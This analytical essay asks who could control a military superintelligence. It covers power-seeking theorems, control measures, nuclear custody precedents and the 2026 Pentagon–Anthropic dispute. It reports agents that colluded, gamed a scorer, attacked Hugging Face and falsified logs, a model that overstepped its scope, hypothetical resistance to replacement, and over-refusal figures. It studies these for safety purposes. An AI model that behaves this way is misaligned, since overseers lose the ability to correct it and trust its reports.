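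Sometimes such a way exists, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. The Bun port added more than a million lines of code, too many for Sumner to check one by one, and he accepted them because they passed the tests and other copies had reviewed them. Rost himself suggests limiting a superintelligence to areas where people can judge it by its results. For the ministry, this would allow better engines and codes that resist attack, but would rule out much of the strategic advice it wanted.

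### Central banks and courts

Most citizens cannot follow a central bank's economic models or a constitutional court's reasoning, so modern governments would already violate Rost's assumption if it required rulers and ruled to be equally expert.

Rost thinks central banks largely satisfy the demand for accountability because their advantage is limited. They publish minutes, answer legislators' questions and can lose their leaders when terms expire. Legislators employ economists who can assess the answers, and shoppers can see whether prices are rising. These checks are also partly independent, since a bank that explains itself badly still has to testify, and politicians can still replace its governor. He argues that the checks would fail together with a superintelligence, because each depends on outsiders being able to evaluate what the system is doing.

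Courts rely on outside experts in a similar way. Rost observes that a 200-page judgment may be hard to read, but a sufficiently diligent person could work through it. A defendant does not have to, because a lawyer can find a mistake and appeal to a higher court, where other judges have had the same training.

These examples suggest that Rost's assumption is right but easy to misread. Citizens can live under institutions far more expert than they are, as long as enough people outside those institutions can check the work and have reason to report what they find. A superintelligence would therefore be different once no independent person could check its work, not simply because it was cleverer than most people. This could happen sooner in a defence ministry than elsewhere, because secrecy already limits how many people are allowed to check.

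Another AI system might take over the lawyer's job. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human experts later found, but gave the most damaging faults no more prominence than minor ones. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Both papers were bad, so the study could not show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one. A minister whose two AI advisers disagreed about a war plan would have the same trouble deciding which to believe.

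## Whether it would have aims of its own

A minister who cannot check a war plan has to trust the aims of the system that wrote it. If the system's builders did not want those aims and could not correct them, the system would pass the independence test. No ministry would order such a system on purpose, but the worry is that unwanted aims would arise as a by-product of the ones it chose.

### How an ordinary goal could lead to a bid for power

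The argument from instrumental convergence, which Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, traces to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, runs roughly like this:

1. The system has goals, and it chooses actions because they promote those goals.
2. Some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, would help it achieve almost any goal in almost any situation.
3. The system is capable enough to notice this.
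4. It will therefore tend to pursue those things, whatever its original goal was.
5. People own many of those things and can switch the system off, so it will end up taking power away from people.

Suppose the ministry tells its system to keep a besieged port supplied, then decides halfway through to replace the system with a newer model. If the system expects the newer model to do the job worse, it has a reason to prevent the replacement. Preventing the replacement would be a goal the ministry did not choose.

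David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the argument moves too quickly after step 2. Step 2 is about what would be useful, while step 4 is about what agents will do, and agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Step 5 is a much stronger claim than step 4. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

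### When going rogue would make sense to the system

In an essay from a series on solving the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true for an AI system to seek power in ways nobody intended. He admits that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague.

Some of his conditions are about agency. The system must be able to make plans, act on them, stick to one long enough to carry it out, and consider some that involve going rogue. Others are about motivation. The system must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code doesn't have time to profit from stolen computers, but one responsible for a five-year military build-up might have enough.

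Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good automated employee would meet them too. He is less sure about the remaining condition, that the system must prefer going rogue to its best alternative. Whether it does depends on how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, how likely it is to succeed, and how content it is with its present job.

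An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose the ministry's system assigns a value of 100 to the power, −20 to the lying and sabotage needed to get it, −50 to a failed attempt and 30 to carrying on with its work. With an even chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.5 × (100 − 20) − 0.5 × 50 = 15, which is less than 30, so the system keeps working. With a 95 per cent chance, the attempt is worth 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 50 = 73.5, so it goes rogue.

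The ministry could try to push the chance of success below about 62 per cent through better security, so that the attempt would no longer be worthwhile. Carlsmith calls this option control. It could also try to train the system to mind lying and sabotage much more, which he calls motivation control. If its aversion to them rose from 20 to 70, the attempt would be worth only 26 even with a 95 per cent chance of success. Carlsmith points out that societies use both methods against crime, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

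A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would upset this arrangement. It would hardly need to worry about failure, and with so many routes to power it could probably find one that its scruples allowed. Even a slight preference for power could then be enough to lead it to take over. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if progress were very fast. Weaker AI systems would already exist by then, and some would be guarding the new one, so the ministry would also depend on the guards not going rogue, either alone or together with the system they guarded.

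### What the theorems prove

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the argument a mathematical form, which Thorstad explains in detail. They model a system that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define its power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward for the present state, and V(*s*) is the total reward the system can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the system gives to each step's reward relative to the step before. The average is over all the reward schemes the system might have. Power in this sense is how well placed a system is to get what it wants when we do not yet know what that is.

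A simple case shows how having more options gives a system more power. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a system that someone has permanently shut down gets only that one state's reward, so by the formula its power is 1/2. A system that can choose between two permanent states will take the better one, so its power is 2/3. With 99 permanent states to choose from, its power is 0.99.

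The theorems hold even if the rewards are not random in this way. Any set of rewards can be assigned to the states in many different orders. If one move leads to all the possibilities that another does, and others as well, then across all those orders, at least as many assignments favour the move with more possibilities. With 100 states, one of which is shutdown, and 100 different rewards, shutdown gets the best reward in only one of every 100 assignments, and in that sense most reward schemes favour staying on.

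This result covers which actions would be best under most possible reward schemes. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that systems that give heavy weight to future rewards will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Why Thorstad is unconvinced

Thorstad's main objection is that engineers choose a system's rewards rather than assigning them at random. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of those four acts would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to attack her. Similarly, there may be very many reward schemes under which a military system should resist shutdown, but the ministry might still choose one under which it should not.

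He also shows that the counting argument can easily give the opposite answer. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the system can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward schemes favour going there. One can reply that a clever system would recognise that all those states amount to being switched off, but then we can no longer predict much about its behaviour from the number of states. If the system would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to retire it.

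An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, divides the universe into regions and sets a weight for how much the system cares about each. The system will strip a region of resources whenever it can gain more elsewhere than it loses there, even if it cares somewhat about that region. Thorstad replies that the designers set the weights and would naturally give a high one to the region where people live, in which case resources would flow towards people.

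This reply is less reassuring when the designer is a defence ministry. The ministry would surely give its own citizens a high weight, but it might give the enemy's territory a low one, and a neutral country that neither side had thought about might get none at all. The model would then predict roughly the outcome that foreigners fear.

Thorstad also objects that the models assume a system clever enough to defeat humanity but describe its mind with tools that psychologists consider inadequate for people. He adds that they leave out moral understanding, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. He accepts that a system might understand morality without caring about it, but says this needs an argument.

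Thorstad himself gives that argument a starting point by distinguishing what training rewards from what a system comes to pursue. He uses the distinction to show that the models are too simple, but it also means that a system could develop aims a ministry didn't intend, even if the ministry chose the right rewards.

I think Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that AI would disempower humanity, but the independence test requires much less. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume little about a system's designers, convergence holds only for keeping options open, leaving less to chance and preserving the system's current goals. The last of these is close to what a ministry should fear, because it could make the system resist a change of orders. The tendency need not be strong, and good training might overcome it.

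### Whether people would have to lose power

Bales (2024) argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that people would not necessarily lose power if the system sought and gained it. He distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains the power to do many things, and the patients gain some too. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, so it does not directly imply that a system will want to rule anyone.

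A superintelligence might try to control people, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales thinks this would require abilities within a certain range, which he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not control people, and a strong enough one might have no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. Force is also not always the best method. Countries often trade for what they want because wars are expensive and even the stronger side can lose. If several AI systems were competing, people might also find allies among them.

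But people could lose power without anyone ruling them. A system that used up enough land, energy and materials could leave them unable to live decent lives, whatever its aims toward them. A system with a modest goal would need few resources, so this possibility depends mainly on whether the system's goals are what Bales calls broadly scoped, meaning that they cover long periods and large areas and that more is always better. It doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone.

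In a stranger case, AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and leave people in charge of most of the Earth, perhaps because people have weapons that make the planet not worth seizing. People could still build a good society there, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation did.

Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and pursue power without limit, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power without limit.

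The military setting weakens one of his reassurances. He assumes that a system seeking power would have to weigh the drawbacks of using force against the benefits of trade. A military's superintelligence would already have access to cyber forces and weapon designs, and its training would have made it good at using them. Trade might still benefit it more in the long run, but using force would be easier for it than for a system that a bank had bought to manage its accounts.

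### What a defence customer would ask for

A defence ministry might deliberately ask for a system that seeks resources and survival, so these aims might not need to arise through instrumental convergence. Armies want equipment that keeps working under attack, carries on when communications fail, deceives the enemy and denies it supplies. A military specification would therefore include behaviour that would be alarming in a commercial product.

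An office assistant can accept a shutdown order from whoever is in charge of it. A military system has to assume that the enemy will try to send it fake shutdown orders, and in guarding against those it might also reject a real one. Engineers can reduce this risk by authenticating orders, as armed forces already do. But after a coup, or with half the government dead, the system might have to judge for itself whose order was valid.

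The ministry would also want the system to obey all orders except unlawful ones. Obeying orders and refusing unlawful ones are consistent in principle, and armies try to teach soldiers to do both. But doing both is difficult when an order's lawfulness depends on disputed facts. If officers say that a hospital is a command post, a system that takes their word for it will obey almost any order they give, while one that relies on its own judgement will sometimes refuse lawful orders.

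A system that judges lawfulness well could still frustrate its commanders by refusing many lawful orders. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 orders are unlawful, and the system refuses 90 of those but also 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It will refuse 495 lawful orders, so about 85 per cent of its refusals will be mistakes. A ministry at war would be tempted to train the system to stop refusing, which might remove the correct refusals as well as the mistaken ones.

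The refusals are no evidence of independence if the ministry can remove them, since they last only as long as the ministry wants them. If the builders made the refusals impossible to remove, the refusals would bind even a minister who wanted to commit a crime, but by the independence test the system would then have an aim that its owner could not change. It matters whether the system only declines to act or tries to stop others, because it would need no extra power to refuse to bomb a hospital but might have to seize the aircraft to prevent the bombing.

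### What the incidents of 2026 show about present systems

These arguments are about systems that do not exist. Current AI agents sometimes go beyond what people have told them to do, and this behaviour has at least three possible explanations. Someone may have specified the task badly, in which case clearer instructions or a better task should fix the problem. Training may have taught the agent a habit of pursuing any goal past the limits people set. That habit should appear across many tasks and weaken with retraining. Or the agent may have a lasting aim of its own, which it would pursue whatever its task was and try to protect from retraining. A system would be fully independent only if it had a lasting aim that its builders could not remove.

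The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had given its agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and many of them began looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had reached their results, and they attacked Hugging Face to get round that check, but the scorer did not make one.

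A badly specified task cannot fully explain the attack. The impossible exercises fit that explanation, but the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical and joined in anyway. According to METR, they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others.

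The agents shared the aim of passing the exercises OpenAI had set, and METR does not report that they wanted anything beyond that. Their willingness to sacrifice their own scores could therefore reflect that assigned goal rather than a lasting aim of their own. A habit of overdoing an assigned goal, combined with a habit of cooperating, would explain most of what they did. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which also suggests a habit, though METR did not investigate that period.

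The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence about their motives, partly because they seem to have assumed the scorer would not read it. They tried to falsify the records of their actions but made little effort to falsify their reasoning. METR found altered entries, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the records it assessed. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but a ministry that relied on such records to supervise its system would still be misled.

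Not every agent joined in. One stayed out after reasoning that the activity was malicious, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asks for its name so that people can honour it. One refusal is little evidence of what that agent would do elsewhere. Another commenter criticises the terms on which OpenAI admitted the investigators. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment apart from free computing credits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

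METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those facts would best show whether the behaviour was a habit or a lasting aim. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to find out, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

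### Better workers that stay within bounds less often

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra further supports the idea of a learned habit. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

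Training for persistence may also teach a system to overstep, which would explain why the two changes appeared together here. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI was still looking for the cause. If it is correct, it would be a problem for a defence ministry, which wants persistence more than most customers do. The tests provide little evidence about lasting aims, because a model that oversteps to complete its user's task could look the same in them as one with some further purpose.

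The evidence on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of its simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests did not include OpenAI's usual safeguards.

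Both findings could be true. The two organisations ran different tests, and the institute's figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. If two models tried equally often, the more capable one would complete more attacks and look worse.

The institute's more revealing finding is that, in some runs, Astra kept attacking after it had been told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it concluded that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. Unclear instructions cannot explain those runs. The institute cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, so it remains unclear whether it would do the same with real targets.

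In each of these cases the builder could still act. OpenAI withheld one model and, after another agent got past its network restrictions in September, paused work involving outside tools for its most capable systems. So even if some of these agents briefly pursued aims that nobody wanted, they did not meet the other half of the independence test. A superintelligence with only the same habit might meet it if its task was to win a war and it came to treat its own ministry's attempts to correct it as another obstacle.

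## Who would control a system built by a government

Even if the ministry's attempts to correct its system worked, someone would still have to decide what to correct. People arguing about control often confuse the question of which humans should give the orders with the question of whether the system would obey any human. Politicians and judges mostly argue about the first, while Aguirre and other AI researchers mostly ask the second. A general could win a struggle for the system and then find that it obeyed nobody, or someone with no right to command the system could control it because it was perfectly obedient.

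### What changes when the agent knows more

Both questions involve the principal-agent problem. A minister who delegates a campaign to a general can check the results, consult another general, or dismiss the first. These remedies work only if the minister can eventually tell good generalship from bad.

Suppose the minister has to decide how many brigades to send to a threatened border. As far as the minister knows, the right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, and the damage from a wrong choice equals the square of the error. Sending 6 brigades, the minister's best guess, does average damage of 12²/12 = 12. The general knows the right number but likes a large command and always sends 3 too many, which does damage of 3² = 9, so the minister does better to let the general decide. Subtracting 3 from the general's request would not work for long, because a general who expected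 this would ask for 6 too many.

If the ministry's own analysts could narrow the range to 6 brigades, the minister's choice would do average damage of only 6²/12 = 3, and the minister should keep the decision. In general, for a range of *w* brigades and a bias of *b*, delegating is better when *b* is less than *w*/√12, or about 0.29*w*. It therefore makes sense to accept more bias when the minister knows less. A ministry that dismissed its analysts after buying a superintelligence would have good reason to leave decisions to the system even if its aims matched the ministry's rather poorly.

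A minister would have some idea of a general's bias from long experience with generals. Nobody has that experience with a superintelligence, and its bias might not become apparent until it affected an important decision.

### Five possible controllers

The head of government has the strongest legal claim to control the system. In the United States, the president is commander-in-chief and can dismiss most of the people who might resist. Engineers could also make the system require a personal code from the president before it accepts major orders. But presidents don't train models or read their records, so they would depend on the people who do, or on the system itself, for what they know about it. An impostor might also steal the code. Even a genuine order, such as "end the war on good terms", would leave nearly all the decisions to the system.

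Military commanders would control the buildings, the guards and the network connections, so they could cut the system's power, though that would be hard in the middle of a war it was running for them. They could also influence it by choosing what information to give it, as an air force might do to get more aircraft. But guarding the computer would not show them what its software had learned to do.

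The project's technical staff would shape the system before any commander saw it. They would choose the training material and the behaviour to reward, and they would hold the passwords to the weights. A few of them could train the system to have a secret loyalty that appeared only in response to a particular phrase, which the ministry's testers might never type. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a programmer could hide a trapdoor that nobody would find by reading a program's source code.

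The engineers would lose control if training produced something they had not intended, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's agents in 2026. Judging by Anthropic's figures, engineers also seem to share more and more of their work with earlier models, so some of the "staff" who shaped a future system might be AI.

A contracted company employs the engineers who work on the system. It can write limits into the contract, and it decides what the next version will do and whether to sell it. It loses this control if the government finds another supplier, takes over the work or forces the company to cooperate.

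The rules trained into the model are the only candidate that isn't a person or a group of people. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, reports that Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it would train Claude on an 84-page constitution meant to instil "good judgment", instead of hard-coding a list of rules. A trained rule can operate when nobody is watching, and it can apply to the people who wrote it. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such a rule fails if training does not instil it, if its writers overlooked the situation, or if someone retrains the model. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, considers such documents the place where people have the most influence over a model's values, so whoever writes them also has considerable power.

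From the head of government down to the engineers, people have less legal authority over the system but mostly more direct influence on its behaviour. A president can dismiss the engineers but can't do their job. Ministers have always depended on experts in this way, but those experts could not build lasting instructions into every member of the general staff, as engineers could with a system that did the staff's work.

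### Custody of nuclear weapons

The nearest precedent is the American argument over who should hold the atomic bomb. The army had run the Manhattan Project, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave its bombs, factories and nuclear material to the Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians appointed by the president. The armed forces would use the bombs in a war, but civilians would own and guard them until the president ordered a transfer. This was practical because crews stored an early bomb's nuclear core separately.

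The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs because they thought collecting them from civilians would take too long. President Truman refused in 1948, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he released nine bombs to the air force. The armed forces received many more under President Eisenhower, because they wanted weapons close to where they might use them and because engineers had begun to seal the core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer guard it separately. By the end of the 1960s the armed forces had custody of the finished stockpile. The 1946 act let the president deliver weapons to them whenever he thought national defence required it.

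Coded locks then did some of the work that civilian guards had done. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft. A soldier who seized one of these weapons could not set it off without the code. But people could still defeat the purpose of a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The air force denies this.

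A ministry could borrow much from how governments have controlled nuclear weapons. It could give a civilian agency custody of the model's weights, let the armed forces use the model but not retrain it, and require codes from two people for the most dangerous orders. These measures would help establish which humans gave an order. They would do much less to ensure that the system carried it out as intended, because a superintelligence, unlike a warhead, would have to interpret its orders. If the president ordered it to keep a port open, it would have to decide which ships to sink and whether the order still applied after a ceasefire. It might interpret the order differently from the president, even if a code proved that the president had given it.

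An AI system's ability to interpret orders can also be a protection. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from training and later discharged him. An AI system, unlike a warhead, might ask the same question, but the air force's treatment of Hering suggests that a ministry might not welcome it.

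### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought over control of an AI system far short of superintelligence. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

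On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either name it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which he formally made on 3 March under two laws.

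Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, which would work poorly during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of mission-critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

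Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. But it thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On that view of the law, a promise to stay within it would not be enough. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

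Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about how AI should be used than about who should decide. In February, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out both uses, while the Pentagon wanted to apply the law itself.

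Anthropic had little control over a model it had already delivered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not alter Claude Gov, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. To update the model, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the Pentagon would test before using. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. By August the government had retreated from its claim that the company had a back door into the system.

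Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one of the laws, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", was unlawful, partly because the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers "any person", and the majority held that it did not require bad motives. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain uses, even if it does so with "noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this law, like the first, required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

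Under the appeals court's reasoning, a company can influence a model it has no access to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasonably describes how control works, whatever one thinks of the legal conclusion. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises that conclusion because the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

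The majority's main practical worry was that a model might refuse during an operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly. The evidence for this was thin. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Still, refusals are more dangerous in a military operation, where one could kill a pilot, so a ministry would have reason to worry even if they were rare.

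At a hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies in its classified systems. Replacing Anthropic therefore changed which companies had trained the Pentagon's models, but gave the Pentagon no better way to know what those models would do.

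On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

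*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December, and the designation under the second law remained in force.

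Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had clearly won. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, though Michael said on 20 November that it no longer used Claude for "war activities". Anthropic says the supply chain risk designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the company went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A government can stop buying from a company that large, but it may struggle to coerce it.

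### What Washington did in the autumn of 2026

The administration took two further steps on 29 September, but neither settles who controls advanced AI. The executive order changed the technology's official name but kept the old legal definition. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It concerns how companies run themselves, so it would not restrain an officer using a finished model.

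Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials, including Emil Michael. The Force is a committee, not a branch of the armed forces. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that it has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Clayton said it had also set out a path for carrying out the accord.

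The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, so the Force's recommendations were not yet due in December. The study of model control could be relevant to who should command a military system, but the Force had so far only commissioned it.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own, which will work with Clayton. Its job is to stop foreign states, criminals and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. It also absorbs a unit created to challenge state AI laws, according to The White Rabbit Report's newsletter *The Task Force Is Real*, which summarises the department's memo. If that unit succeeded, the federal government could face fewer checks from the states on its own use of AI.

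### Whether the government should build it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project. This is unusual for the head of an AI company to say, since such a project could take over his business, although it might also pay his company a great deal.

One main argument for a government project is accountability. Voters can remove a government, legislators control its budget, and officials swear an oath to the constitution, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board and shareholders. Hegseth appealed to accountability when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. The other main argument is security. Aschenbrenner argued that a company is poorly placed to keep out foreign spies.

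Secrecy is the main argument against a government project. Much of what the public knows about the agents that misbehaved in 2026 comes from the companies involved and from outside investigators such as METR. In a classified project, the same behaviour might be known only to people who would risk prison by describing it. The government would also be both the builder and the user of the system. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and other customers. An office inside a ministry could object to an order, but it could hardly sue the ministry.

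Courts may not help even an outsider much in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

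Companies keep secrets too, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. A fair comparison between company and government projects therefore depends on who outside each project is allowed to inspect it. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the Manhattan Project's money was for. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act created a joint committee of Congress and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. In 1960, committee members with security clearances toured bases in Europe and were alarmed at how lightly some of the weapons were guarded, which the armed forces had tolerated. Their concern helped bring about the coded locks.

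The security argument is therefore the stronger of the two, but it doesn't require government ownership, because the state could help guard a company's computers. The accountability argument holds only if the project has overseers, like the joint committee, who can inspect it and do not answer to the people running it. A ministry that built its own superintelligence without such overseers would be less accountable than a company under a contract that others could read.

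### Systems that put the law above orders

Some lawyers would rather limit what any commander can order. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to obey the law even when their principal orders them to break it. They want to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that would commit any crime for their principal without fear of prison. Under their proposal, the law could impose duties on AI agents without recognising them as legal persons. They are especially concerned about agents that do government work, where human subordinates can now refuse illegal orders, including orders to help with a coup.

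One objection is that what the law requires is often unclear. When Hegseth told military contractors on 27 February to stop all business with Anthropic, a law-following system at the Pentagon would have had to decide whether to enforce the order. Lin ruled that the order exceeded Hegseth's authority, but only after six months of litigation, and the appeals judges disagreed about the related designation. A system could refuse only plainly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to a lawyer. That would work for most contracts, but an air defence crew might have only a few minutes to decide.

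It also matters whose reading of the law the system follows. In 2002 lawyers in the US Justice Department wrote opinions that approved waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods. A system that deferred to the government's lawyers would have accepted those opinions. But a system that followed its own reading could overrule elected officials on disputed questions, which is close to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

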